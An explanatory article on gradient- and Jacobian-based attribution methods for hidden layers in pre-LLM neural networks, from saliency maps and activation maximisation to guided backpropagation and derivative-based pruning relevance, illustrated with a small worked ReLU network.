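# Jacobian and gradient-based attribution inside neural networks before large language models

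## What the Jacobian of a hidden layer measures

Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives to find out which parts of a neural network matter to its output. They are best known for heatmaps over photographs, in which the bright pixels are those that most affect an image classifier's answer. From the late 1980s, researchers applied the same calculus to quantities inside the network to learn what its inner parts respond to and how strongly the output depends on them. Their central object is the Jacobian, the matrix of all first derivatives of one set of values with respect to another.

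Several methods from 2023 to 2026 use these derivatives to interpret large language models, so people now ask about the older work. In July 2026, for instance, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses a Jacobian averaged over many prompts to turn a model's hidden state into words.

The older work runs up to about 2020 and concerns image classifiers, recurrent networks (which read a sequence one step at a time) and small text networks. BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, is a borderline case because it is a transformer, like today's large language models, but its two original versions had only 110 million and 340 million parameters. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Raghu and Schmidt, 2020) describes two branches of interpretability research: tools that find the input features most critical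 to a prediction, and techniques that analyse a network's hidden representations directly. Derivatives taken at a hidden layer belong partly to each branch.

### Layers, units and slices

A neural network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the unit is either on or off.

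A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show almost everything that follows:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

At the input $x = (2, 1)$, the first unit receives $2 - 1 = 1$ and is on, while the second receives $2 + 1 - 4 = -1$ and is off. So $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 3$.

To study a hidden layer, we split the network $f$ at that layer into a lower part $h$ and an upper part $g$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The list of activations at the split is $z = h(x)$. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls the pair $\langle g, h \rangle$ a slice. In the small network, $h$ maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $z = (h_1, h_2)$, and $g$ maps $z$ to $3h_1 - 2h_2$.

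The definition requires $f$ to return a single number but doesn't specify which one. It can be the score for one class, or the difference between two scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible", to study why the network prefers one to the other.

### Two derivatives at the same layer

A slice has a lower and an upper half, and each has its own derivative.

The Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input belongs to the lower half. It has one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. At $x = (2, 1)$ it is

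$$J_h(x) = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of this matrix gives the rates at which one hidden unit changes with each input. The first row means that $h_1$ rises as fast as $x_1$ rises and falls as fast as $x_2$ rises. The second row is all zeros because the pre-activation of $h_2$ is 1 below the threshold, so a small enough change in the input won't turn the unit on.

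The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer is the Jacobian of the upper half of the network. Because the output is a single number, this Jacobian is a vector, here $(3, -2)$. Raising $h_1$ by 0.1 raises $y$ by 0.3, and raising $h_2$ by 0.1 lowers $y$ by 0.2. This assumes that each activation can be changed directly. The entry for $h_2$ is $-2$ even though, at this input, no small change below $h_2$ affects it.

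In the 1995 textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, Bishop defines the Jacobian of a whole network as the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and calls it a measure of "local sensitivity". For example, if the inputs come from instruments with known errors, multiplying those errors by the Jacobian estimates the error in the output. The estimate holds only for small errors, and because the network is nonlinear, one has to recompute the Jacobian for every input.

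### The chain rule joins them

Multiplying the two derivatives gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input:

$$\nabla f(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the chain rule of calculus, and it extends to any depth, so ten layers give ten matrices to multiply. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the same product as a sum over paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. There are two paths from $x_1$ to $y$. The path through $h_1$ contributes $1 \times 1 \times 3 = 3$, and the path through $h_2$ contributes $1 \times 0 \times (-2) = 0$, since the slope of a ReLU that is off is zero.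 The total is 3, as before.

If $x_1$ rises from 2 to 4 and $x_2$ stays at 1, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by $3 \times 2 = 6$, from 3 to 9. The true output is $y = 9 - 2 = 7$, because $h_1$ rises to 3, as the Jacobian predicts, but $h_2$ also switches on and becomes 1.

The prediction was exact until $x_1$ reached 3, where $y$ is 6. Past that point $h_2$ is active and the slope falls from 3 to 1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and within each piece the derivative predicts changes in the output exactly, but it doesn't show where the piece ends. If the bias of $h_2$ were $-400$ instead of $-4$, the Jacobian at $(2, 1)$ would be the same, but the prediction of 9 would have been right.

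### Why one row is cheap and the whole matrix is not

The crudest way to estimate a derivative is to change an input slightly, rerun the network and measure the change in the output. This takes at least one extra run per input and suffers from rounding error. Bishop recommends it only for checking software that computes derivatives analytically.

The proper way to compute the Jacobian is automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary step of a program, using numerical values rather than formulas. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) surveys its two modes.

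Forward mode starts from one input and carries rates of change up through the network alongside the ordinary values. Starting from $x_1$, it assigns a rate of 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Then $h_1$ changes at rate 1 and $h_2$ at rate 0, and these are the entries in the first column of $J_h$. The second column takes another pass, starting from $x_2$.

Reverse mode runs the network forward once, then works backwards from one chosen value. A backward pass from $h_1$ gives $(1, -1)$ at the input, which is the first row of $J_h$. A backward pass from $y$ gives $(3, -2)$ at the hidden layer and $(3, -3)$ at the input, so a single pass from the output gives its gradient at every layer. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) builds the full Jacobian one row at a time from backward products, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows how to extract its columns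 with forward products.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, is reverse-mode differentiation applied to the network's error. Several people invented it independently before Rumelhart and colleagues popularized it in 1986. To get the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, which training needs, the algorithm also computes derivatives with respect to the hidden units. Attribution therefore needed little new machinery. A researcher replaces the error with a class score and keeps the hidden-layer derivatives, which training discards after use.

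According to Baydin and colleagues, computing the full Jacobian of a function with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs takes $n \times c$ times as long as the function itself in forward mode, and $m \times c$ times as long in reverse mode. The constant $c$ is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. They also timed a formula from chemical physics with 50 inputs and one output. Computing its gradient took 28.6 times as long as the formula itself by nudging inputs, 7.7 times in forward mode and 2.0 times in reverse mode. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) explains that reverse mode needs more memory because, unlike forward mode, it has to store the intermediate activations until the backward pass uses them.

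Computing a hidden layer's Jacobian takes far more computation than computing the gradient of one class score. VGG16, an image classifier that Leino and colleagues studied, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and has a late hidden layer of 4,096 units. The gradient of one class score with respect to that layer has 4,096 entries and takes one backward pass. For a single image, the Jacobian of that layer with respect to the input has about 617 million entries and takes 4,096 backward passes or 150,528 forward passes.

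This largely explains why so much of the early work used gradients of a single score rather than whole Jacobians. A researcher who only needs the Jacobian multiplied by a vector can compute that product without building the matrix. One forward-mode pass gives the product for any chosen vector, and one backward pass does the same for the transpose.

Computing full Jacobian matrices is now feasible even for language models. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used reverse-mode differentiation to compute 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Backward passes still account for most of the computation in estimating an averaged Jacobian, according to the reference implementation that *U-Space* (2026) cites.

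### Sensitivity and contribution

At the input $(2, 1)$, the output's derivative with respect to $h_2$ is $-2$, two thirds the magnitude of its derivative with respect to $h_1$. Yet $h_2$ is zero, and the output of 3 comes entirely from $h_1$. Whether $h_2$ is important depends on whether one means its sensitivity or its contribution. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when the unit's value changes slightly, which for $h_2$ is $-2$. Contribution is the share of the output credited to the unit relative to a reference state. If the reference is a unit that is off, the contribution of $h_2$ is $-2 \times 0 = 0$.

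Sensitivity and contribution have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out for climate and weather applications. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. The paper uses the example $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. At $(0, 0)$, the derivatives with respect to $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0, so only $X_1$ matters by sensitivity. But the two terms of the sum are 0 and 1, so the whole output comes from $X_2$.

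Ancona and colleagues use money. Suppose capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for two investments $x_1$ and $x_2$. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for that last figure, a slip, since its own total is 115,000.)

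For images, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes sensitivity as answering "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution as answering "what makes this image a car?"

The literature names these two quantities inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call them local and global attribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with text models, calls them sensitivity and saliency, and warns that a model can be sensitive to a word that was not important for its prediction. But a "saliency map" of an image usually shows sensitivities, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* uses "saliency" for the input value itself.

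The simplest way to get from one quantity to the other is to multiply the derivative by the variable's current value. The small network shows when this works.

| | at $x = (2, 1)$ | at $x = (4, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Output $y$ | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient at the hidden layer | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Gradient times activation | 3 and 0, sum 3 | 9 and −2, sum 7 |
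| Gradient at the input | (3, −3) | (1, −5) |
| Gradient times input | 6 and −3, sum 3 | 4 and −5, sum −1 |

At the hidden layer the products add up to the output in both columns, because everything above that layer is linear and has no bias. At the input they add up to the output in the first column but fall 8 short in the second. The missing 8 is the bias of $h_2$, which is $-4$, times the weight of $-2$ that follows it, and this constant is not attributed to any input. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, the products always add up to the output if the network is piecewise linear and scaling its input by any factor of zero or more scales its output by the same factor. ReLU networks without biases meet this condition, but most networks do not. In some of them the derivative is close to zero for a value that the output depends on, a failure called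 saturation that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) aimed to correct.

A unit's activation can't replace either quantity. Leino and colleagues found that the top units by average activation, among the 4,096 in the VGG16 layer, were a much poorer guide to a class than the top units by gradient. They concluded that a unit can be highly active without contributing to the prediction.

Contribution, unlike sensitivity, also depends on the reference state. If the reference is the activations at $(4, 1)$, where $h_2$ is 1, the contribution of $h_2$ at $(2, 1)$ is $-2 \times (0 - 1) = 2$. The unit is off at $(2, 1)$ in both calculations, but with this reference its being off accounts for 2 of the output's 3.

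## What a hidden unit responds to: gradients taken back to the input

Each row of a hidden layer's Jacobian is the gradient of one unit with respect to the input. In an image classifier, researchers can display the row as an image. In the first layer, the gradient of a unit's pre-activation (the weighted sum it computes before its nonlinear function) is the unit's weights, known as its filter, because the sum is linear in the input. A deeper unit's gradient changes from input to input as the units below it switch on and off, so the unit has no single filter.

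Researchers have used this gradient in two ways. Some changed the input step by step in the gradient's direction to produce a pattern that strongly activates the unit. Others computed the gradient once, at a real input, to see which input values the unit is most sensitive to. Both methods also work for an output, such as a class score, and much of the early work used outputs.

### Climbing the gradient

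Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the uphill method, which they called activation maximisation. It looks for

$$x^* = \underset{\|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max}\; h_i(x)$$

where $h_i$ is the pre-activation of unit $i$ and $\rho$ fixes the length of the input vector. Without a fixed length the problem has no solution even for a first-layer unit, since scaling up the right input raises the weighted sum forever. With it, the solution for a first-layer unit is the unit's own filter, scaled to length $\rho$. In the small network of the previous section, $h_1$ receives $x_1 - x_2$, so its best input of length $\sqrt{2}$ is $(1, -1)$, which is also the first row of the Jacobian.

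Finding an input that strongly activates a deeper unit requires a search. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input, took a step along it, and rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images. They repeated this until the activation barely increased.

They tried it on the second and third hidden layers of two kinds of network, both trained without labels. A deep belief network is a stack of layers, each of which learns a probability model of the activations below it. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore a deliberately corrupted input. They trained the networks on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, made by distorting the standard MNIST set, and on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels.

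Erhan and colleagues searched for inputs that maximized the pre-activation of a third-layer unit. From nine random starts, most searches ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum values, although such a complicated function could have many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it was mostly specific to the unit it came from. Some third-layer units trained on digits responded most strongly to shapes that looked like digits, and some units trained on photographs responded most strongly to corners.

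The method failed on slightly larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, where the searches no longer gave the same result. Erhan and colleagues suspected that it had worked before only because digits and tiny patches are simple.

### When the gradient is a sum of filters

A cheaper way to picture a second-layer unit already existed. Lee and colleagues had added up the first-layer filters in 2008, each weighted by its connection to the unit. Erhan and colleagues worked out when this agrees with the gradient. Let $W$ hold the first-layer filters as rows, let $v$ hold the second-layer unit's weights, and let $s = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wx)$ be the first-layer activations. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then $h = v^\top s$, and

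$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^\top \, \mathrm{diag}\big(s \odot (1 - s)\big)\, W$$

The middle factor holds the slopes of the sigmoids. A slope peaks at 1/4 when the activation is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the activation approaches 0 or 1. The gradient is a sum of first-layer filters, each weighted by the product of its unit's connection weight and current slope, so the filters of saturated units contribute almost nothing. If no first-layer unit is saturated, the gradient points roughly along $v^\top W$, the sum that Lee and colleagues used.

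The small network behaves the same way, except that the slope of a ReLU is exactly 0 or 1. Its filters are $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with weights 3 and $-2$. At $(4, 1)$ both units are on, so the gradient is $3(1, -1) - 2(1, 1) = (1, -5)$. At $(2, 1)$ the second unit is off, so the gradient is $3(1, -1) = (3, -3)$.

On the digit networks, summing the 100 most strongly connected filters seemed to recover only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found. Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure for this and compared the images by eye.

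### From digits to photographs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the method on a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They had trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised a class score minus a penalty on the image's squared length, $S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$, instead of fixing the length. They used the raw score rather than the class probability because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. The resulting images were recognisable, though they mixed aspects of a class in one picture.

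Plain gradient ascent on such networks tends to produce images that don't look like anything. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, list the usual symptoms: extreme pixel values, fine repetitive textures, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. These images do activate the unit strongly. To get more natural ones, Yosinski and colleagues followed each gradient step with a small correction $r$, such as a slight blur or a shrinking of all pixel values:

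$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ is the step size.

Synthetic images can reveal responses that are not apparent from real images. In the fifth layer of one network, a feature map (the grid of activations that a single filter produces across an image) responded to both dog faces and flowers on a blanket. The nine training images that activated it most were evidence of the response to dog faces, but none contained flowers, which the synthetic images partly showed.

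*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews the ten years of work that followed Erhan's paper. The most realistic images came from adding a second network, a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a lifelike image. Gradient ascent then adjusts the code instead of the pixels. But the generator can produce little except lifelike images, so a realistic result is weak evidence that the unit responds only to realistic images.

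Nguyen and colleagues also report that searches from different random starts often reach similar results even when a unit responds to several distinct kinds of image. The agreement among Erhan's nine starts therefore doesn't show that a unit responds to only one kind.

### Reading the gradient at one input

Engineers computed input gradients to remove useless inputs well before anyone displayed the gradients as pictures. Takenaga, Abe and colleagues (1990), in *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis*, cut a digit recogniser from 12 input features to 8 without lowering its recognition rate. They worked out the derivative of each output with respect to each input, but chose which inputs to delete by sweeping one input across its range and checking whether the winning category changed. Two networks with different initial weights led them to delete different sets of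 four features, so the result depended on the particular trained network as much as on the task.

Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, includes a paper with Malinowski and Cloete that uses the derivatives themselves. For a network with one hidden layer, their sensitivity matrix is

$$S = D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the hidden and output layers, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices of slopes. This is the Jacobian of the whole network at one training example. To combine the examples, they took root-mean-square, mean absolute or maximum values, because a plain average would let positive and negative sensitivities cancel.

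They tested the method on artificial data with four inputs, one of which had no effect on either output. That input had low sensitivity for both outputs, and after they removed it, the network reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When they removed a necessary input instead, the mean squared error got stuck at about 0.25, well above the target of 0.001. In a noisier test with 20 inputs, two inputs with a small influence ranked below some that had none.

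#### Explanation vectors

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) kept the gradient for each input separate, because an average over a dataset can hide what matters in a single case. For a classifier with two classes, their explanation vector at an input $x_0$ is $\nabla p(x_0)$, the gradient of the predicted probability of the positive class. Their experiments did not use neural networks. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a smooth approximation and differentiated that.

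Their largest test concerned chemicals that cause mutations in DNA. They trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that outputs probabilities, on 2,000 compounds, each described by how often 142 molecular substructures occur in it. They computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. Of ten substructures already known to chemists to cause mutations, nine had mostly positive gradients, and the tenth was rare in the data. All five substructures known to counteract these had negative gradients.

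The individual vectors also showed that epoxides, one of the ten harmful groups, generally raised the predicted probability but had gradients just below zero in steroids. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides. This match is better evidence than most saliency work offers, because the exception was known independently of the model.

#### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues applied the same idea to photographs. They differentiated the score $S_c$ of one class with respect to every pixel and, for each pixel, kept the largest absolute value among its three colour channels:

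$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

In the resulting saliency map, the bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object.

Simonyan and his colleagues tested whether gradients can locate an object in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a program has five guesses to draw a box around the object. They took the most salient 5 percent of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30 percent as samples of the background, then used a standard colour-segmentation program to find the object's outline. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which had been trained on images with boxes. Their network was trained without boxes, but it still did better than the group's entry from the year before, which had been trained with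 them and had an error rate of 50.0 percent. The gradients therefore do carry information about where the object is, but the segmentation program also contributed to the result, and the contest doesn't show how much.

#### Saliency in text

A word has no numerical value like a pixel's brightness, so a text network first turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took the absolute derivative of the class score with respect to each number in that vector. They compared three networks that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains) and an LSTM that reads in both directions.

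For "I hate the movie", all three networks gave "hate" the highest saliency. Saliency was more concentrated on that word in the LSTM than in the simple network, and the bidirectional LSTM gave the other words almost none. Li and colleagues attributed this to the gates, which can filter out irrelevant words.

They also trained a network to read and then reproduce English sentences, using 4 million of them. When it was about to produce "hate", the derivative was largest around "hate" in the input. The input mattered less for words later in the output. The network's prediction of "boring" depended more on the words "plot" and "is", which it had just produced, than on "boring" in the input.

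### Three ways back through a ReLU

Saliency maps of photographs are noisy, and two other methods gave much cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a classifier's layers in reverse using what they called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. They kept one activation in a hidden layer, set the rest of that layer to zero and projected the result back to the pixels. At each layer, the deconvnet undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU and then applies the layer's transposed filters. Pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so the deconvnet needs a record of where each maximum was.

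Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps match ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU. There, backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the unit was off in the forward pass. The deconvnet blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of whether the unit was on. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in either case.

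Four units are enough to cover every combination of signs:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | 5 | 4 | −6 | −7 |
| Passed down by the true gradient | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Passed down by the deconvnet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed down by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the true gradient is a derivative. The deconvnet passes a signal through unit 2, even though that unit is off and can't transmit a small change. Both modified rules discard the −6 at unit 3, even though that unit is on and lowers the output.

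In the small network at $(4, 1)$, both hidden units are on, and the signals passed back to them are 3 and $-2$. The true gradient at the input is $(1, -5)$. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both drop the negative signal and return $(3, -3)$. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.1, which matches the true gradient. Using $(3, -3)$ as the gradient would give a rise of 0.3.

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither method computes a true gradient. They deliberately dropped the negative signals to remove units that work against the one they wanted to picture. They also needed a method for a network without pooling, where the deconvnet has no recorded positions to use and failed to produce recognisable images in the higher layers.

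#### What the cleaner pictures show

Using the deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. They also used it to examine an earlier, prize-winning network, and found that the first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail and the second layer contained artefacts. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the spacing between them. The error rate, counting an answer as correct if it was among five guesses, fell from 18.1 to 16.5 percent. Their network also had denser connections in three later layers, so the filter changes may not explain all of the improvement.

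A clean picture does not necessarily explain a decision, however. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed all three kinds of map for a photograph of a tabby cat, then recomputed them for other, randomly chosen output classes. The true gradient changed greatly, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

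Nie and colleagues explained this with an untrained network that has random weights and one convolutional layer with many filters. A filter is active for a patch of the image when it points partly in the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive weights, so their random differences average out and leave approximately the patch itself. They proved that the map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, for any class. The true gradient also uses negative weights, so the common direction cancels and the result is noise, which is correct for a random network.

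In a network with pooling, the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation because the recorded pooling positions mostly belong to active units. The proofs cover networks with random weights, and the tabby test shows the same insensitivity in a trained network. Later randomisation tests checked a wider range of attribution maps for the same weakness.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their deconvnet pictures by sliding a grey square over the photograph. When the square covered the region shown in the picture, activity in the feature map dropped sharply. This confirms that the deconvnet locates the right part of the photograph. But a method that just redrew the part that activated the unit would probably pass the same test.

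### What would change a unit, and what made it active

Even a true gradient measures how sensitive a unit is to each input, not how much each input contributes to its activation. The unit $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$ has an activation of 1 at both $(4, 1)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$. At the first point $x_1$ supplies four fifths of the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and at the second it supplies half, but the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at both.

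Baehrens and colleagues described a more severe case, in which an input sits at a maximum of the predicted probability. The gradient is zero there, so the explanation vector is also zero, even though these are the inputs classified with the most confidence. They suggested using second derivatives at such points. These can show the axis along which the probability would fall fastest, but not which way to move along it, because moving either way lowers the probability. Second derivatives don't help where the probability is completely flat.

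Li and colleagues found the problem in a real sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple recurrent network correctly rated the sentence as very negative, but nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. Given only "though the plot is interesting", the network predicted positive with high confidence, so the first clause must have decided the original rating despite its low saliency. They concluded that first derivatives are only a rough guide to contributions in a highly nonlinear network.

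Descriptions of the method often failed to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) lists first-derivative saliency among the standard operations for explaining text models and describes it as estimating an input's contribution to the output. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, is one attempt to measure contribution rather than sensitivity.

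Knowing what activates a hidden unit also doesn't show whether the network's answer depends on that unit. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork. But covering the wheel with the grey square changed the probability of the correct class more than covering any other part of the image.

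## How much a hidden unit matters: the derivative with respect to a gate

To find out whether a network's answer depends on a hidden unit, one can remove the unit and measure what changes. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

where $E$ is the network's error on the training set. They wanted to delete the least relevant units and keep a smaller "skeleton" network that would be easier to understand.

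Large outgoing weights are not a reliable sign that a hidden unit is important. The effects of several large weights can cancel, the units they feed may be saturated, and a constant can replace a unit whose activation hardly varies. Measuring relevance exactly takes a separate pass through the training set for every unit. The derivative with respect to a unit's gate gives an estimate with less computation, because backpropagation produces the derivatives for all units at once.

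### From a gate to gradient times activation

Multiply each activation $h_i$ by a gate $a_i$ before passing it on. A gate of 1 leaves the unit as it was and a gate of 0 removes it, so relevance is the error at $a_i = 0$ minus the error at $a_i = 1$. If the error were a straight line between those two points, the difference would be the slope times the change in the gate, which is $-1$:

$$\rho_i \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i}\right|_{a_i = 1}$$

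Nobody has to build the gate, because it stays at 1 throughout. The layer above receives $u_i = a_i h_i$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial u_i}\, h_i$$

At $a_i = 1$, $u_i$ equals $h_i$, and the gate derivative is $h_i \, \partial E / \partial h_i$. This is gradient times activation.

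The derivation also works for an output instead of the error. With gates, the small network computes $y = 3a_1h_1 - 2a_2h_2$. At $(4, 1)$ the gate derivatives are 9 and $-2$, the same products of gradient and activation as before. Removing $h_1$ lowers $y$ by 9, from 7 to $-2$, and removing $h_2$ raises it by 2, from 7 to 9. The estimates are exact because $y$ is linear in the gates.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) similarly describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero. For a nonzero reference value $h_i'$, the estimated effect is $(h_i' - h_i)\,\partial y/\partial h_i$. Attribution patching, a method for language models, takes $h_i'$ from a second prompt.

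### How well the estimate worked

Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error but measured relevance with absolute error, which required a second backward pass. The small network shows why. Suppose the target at $(4, 1)$ is 7.1, so the output of 7 is almost right:

| | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| With $h_1$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Without $h_1$ | 82.81 | 9.1 |
| Exact relevance of $h_1$ | 82.8 | 9 |
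| Estimate from the gate derivative | 1.8 | 9 |

The derivative of the squared error is proportional to the remaining error, so the estimate shrinks towards zero as the output approaches the target. The derivative of the absolute error doesn't shrink in this way. It would have the wrong sign if the output overshot the target, but these networks' outputs lay between $-1$ and 1 and the targets were $-1$ or 1, so overshooting was impossible.

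The result of one test depended on the choice of error. A network with four binary inputs, A, B, C and D, had to turn its output on when A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. With two hidden units, one learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Mozer and Smolensky said the rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs and the exception unit for one. Over 100 runs, the average estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

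With squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which is the wrong order. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and outweighed the other 15 inputs in the derivative.

In another test, the "cue salience" task, input A alone determined the output, while B and C were only correlated with it. These are averages over 100 runs:

| | A | B | C | D |
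|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Exact relevance | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights make B look more than a third as important as A, but removing B hardly changes the error. The estimate correctly puts A far ahead, but it is less than a tenth of the exact value. It also ranks the other three inputs, whose effects are all close to zero, in the wrong order. The estimate is probably too small because a trained output sits near the flat end of its sigmoid, where the slope is much lower than the average slope between a gate of 1 and a gate of 0.

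A rough ranking was enough for pruning. In the "train problem", a network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was sufficient. Six of the seven features were partly correlated with the answer, and the trained network used nearly all of them. Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant input, retrained the network, and repeated this until two inputs remained. The remaining pair was sufficient in all 100 runs. Random removal would succeed 9.5 percent of the time, since 2 of the 21 possible pairs work. Other pruning procedures they tried succeeded in 50 to 90 percent of runs.

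Starting with extra hidden units and pruning them also helped networks learn. On a task that required selecting one of four inputs, 17 percent of networks with four hidden units failed to learn. Networks that started with eight and were pruned to four never failed.

Segee and Carter's 1991 study, *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, was less favourable to the relevance estimate. They trained networks to compute the sine of a number and then set individual weights to zero. The estimate tracked a unit's true relevance, but the size of the unit's weights tracked it just as well and required no extra computation. Their task had only one input and one output, though, and weight size did much worse in most later tests on large image networks.

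### Why a trained network calls for second derivatives

Scaling a unit's gate has the same effect as scaling all its outgoing weights. If $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}}$$

Training pushes the derivatives on the right towards zero. At a minimum of the error, their averages over the training set are all zero, so every gate derivative is zero, however much the unit matters. Mozer and Smolensky partly avoided this by training with one error function and differentiating another.

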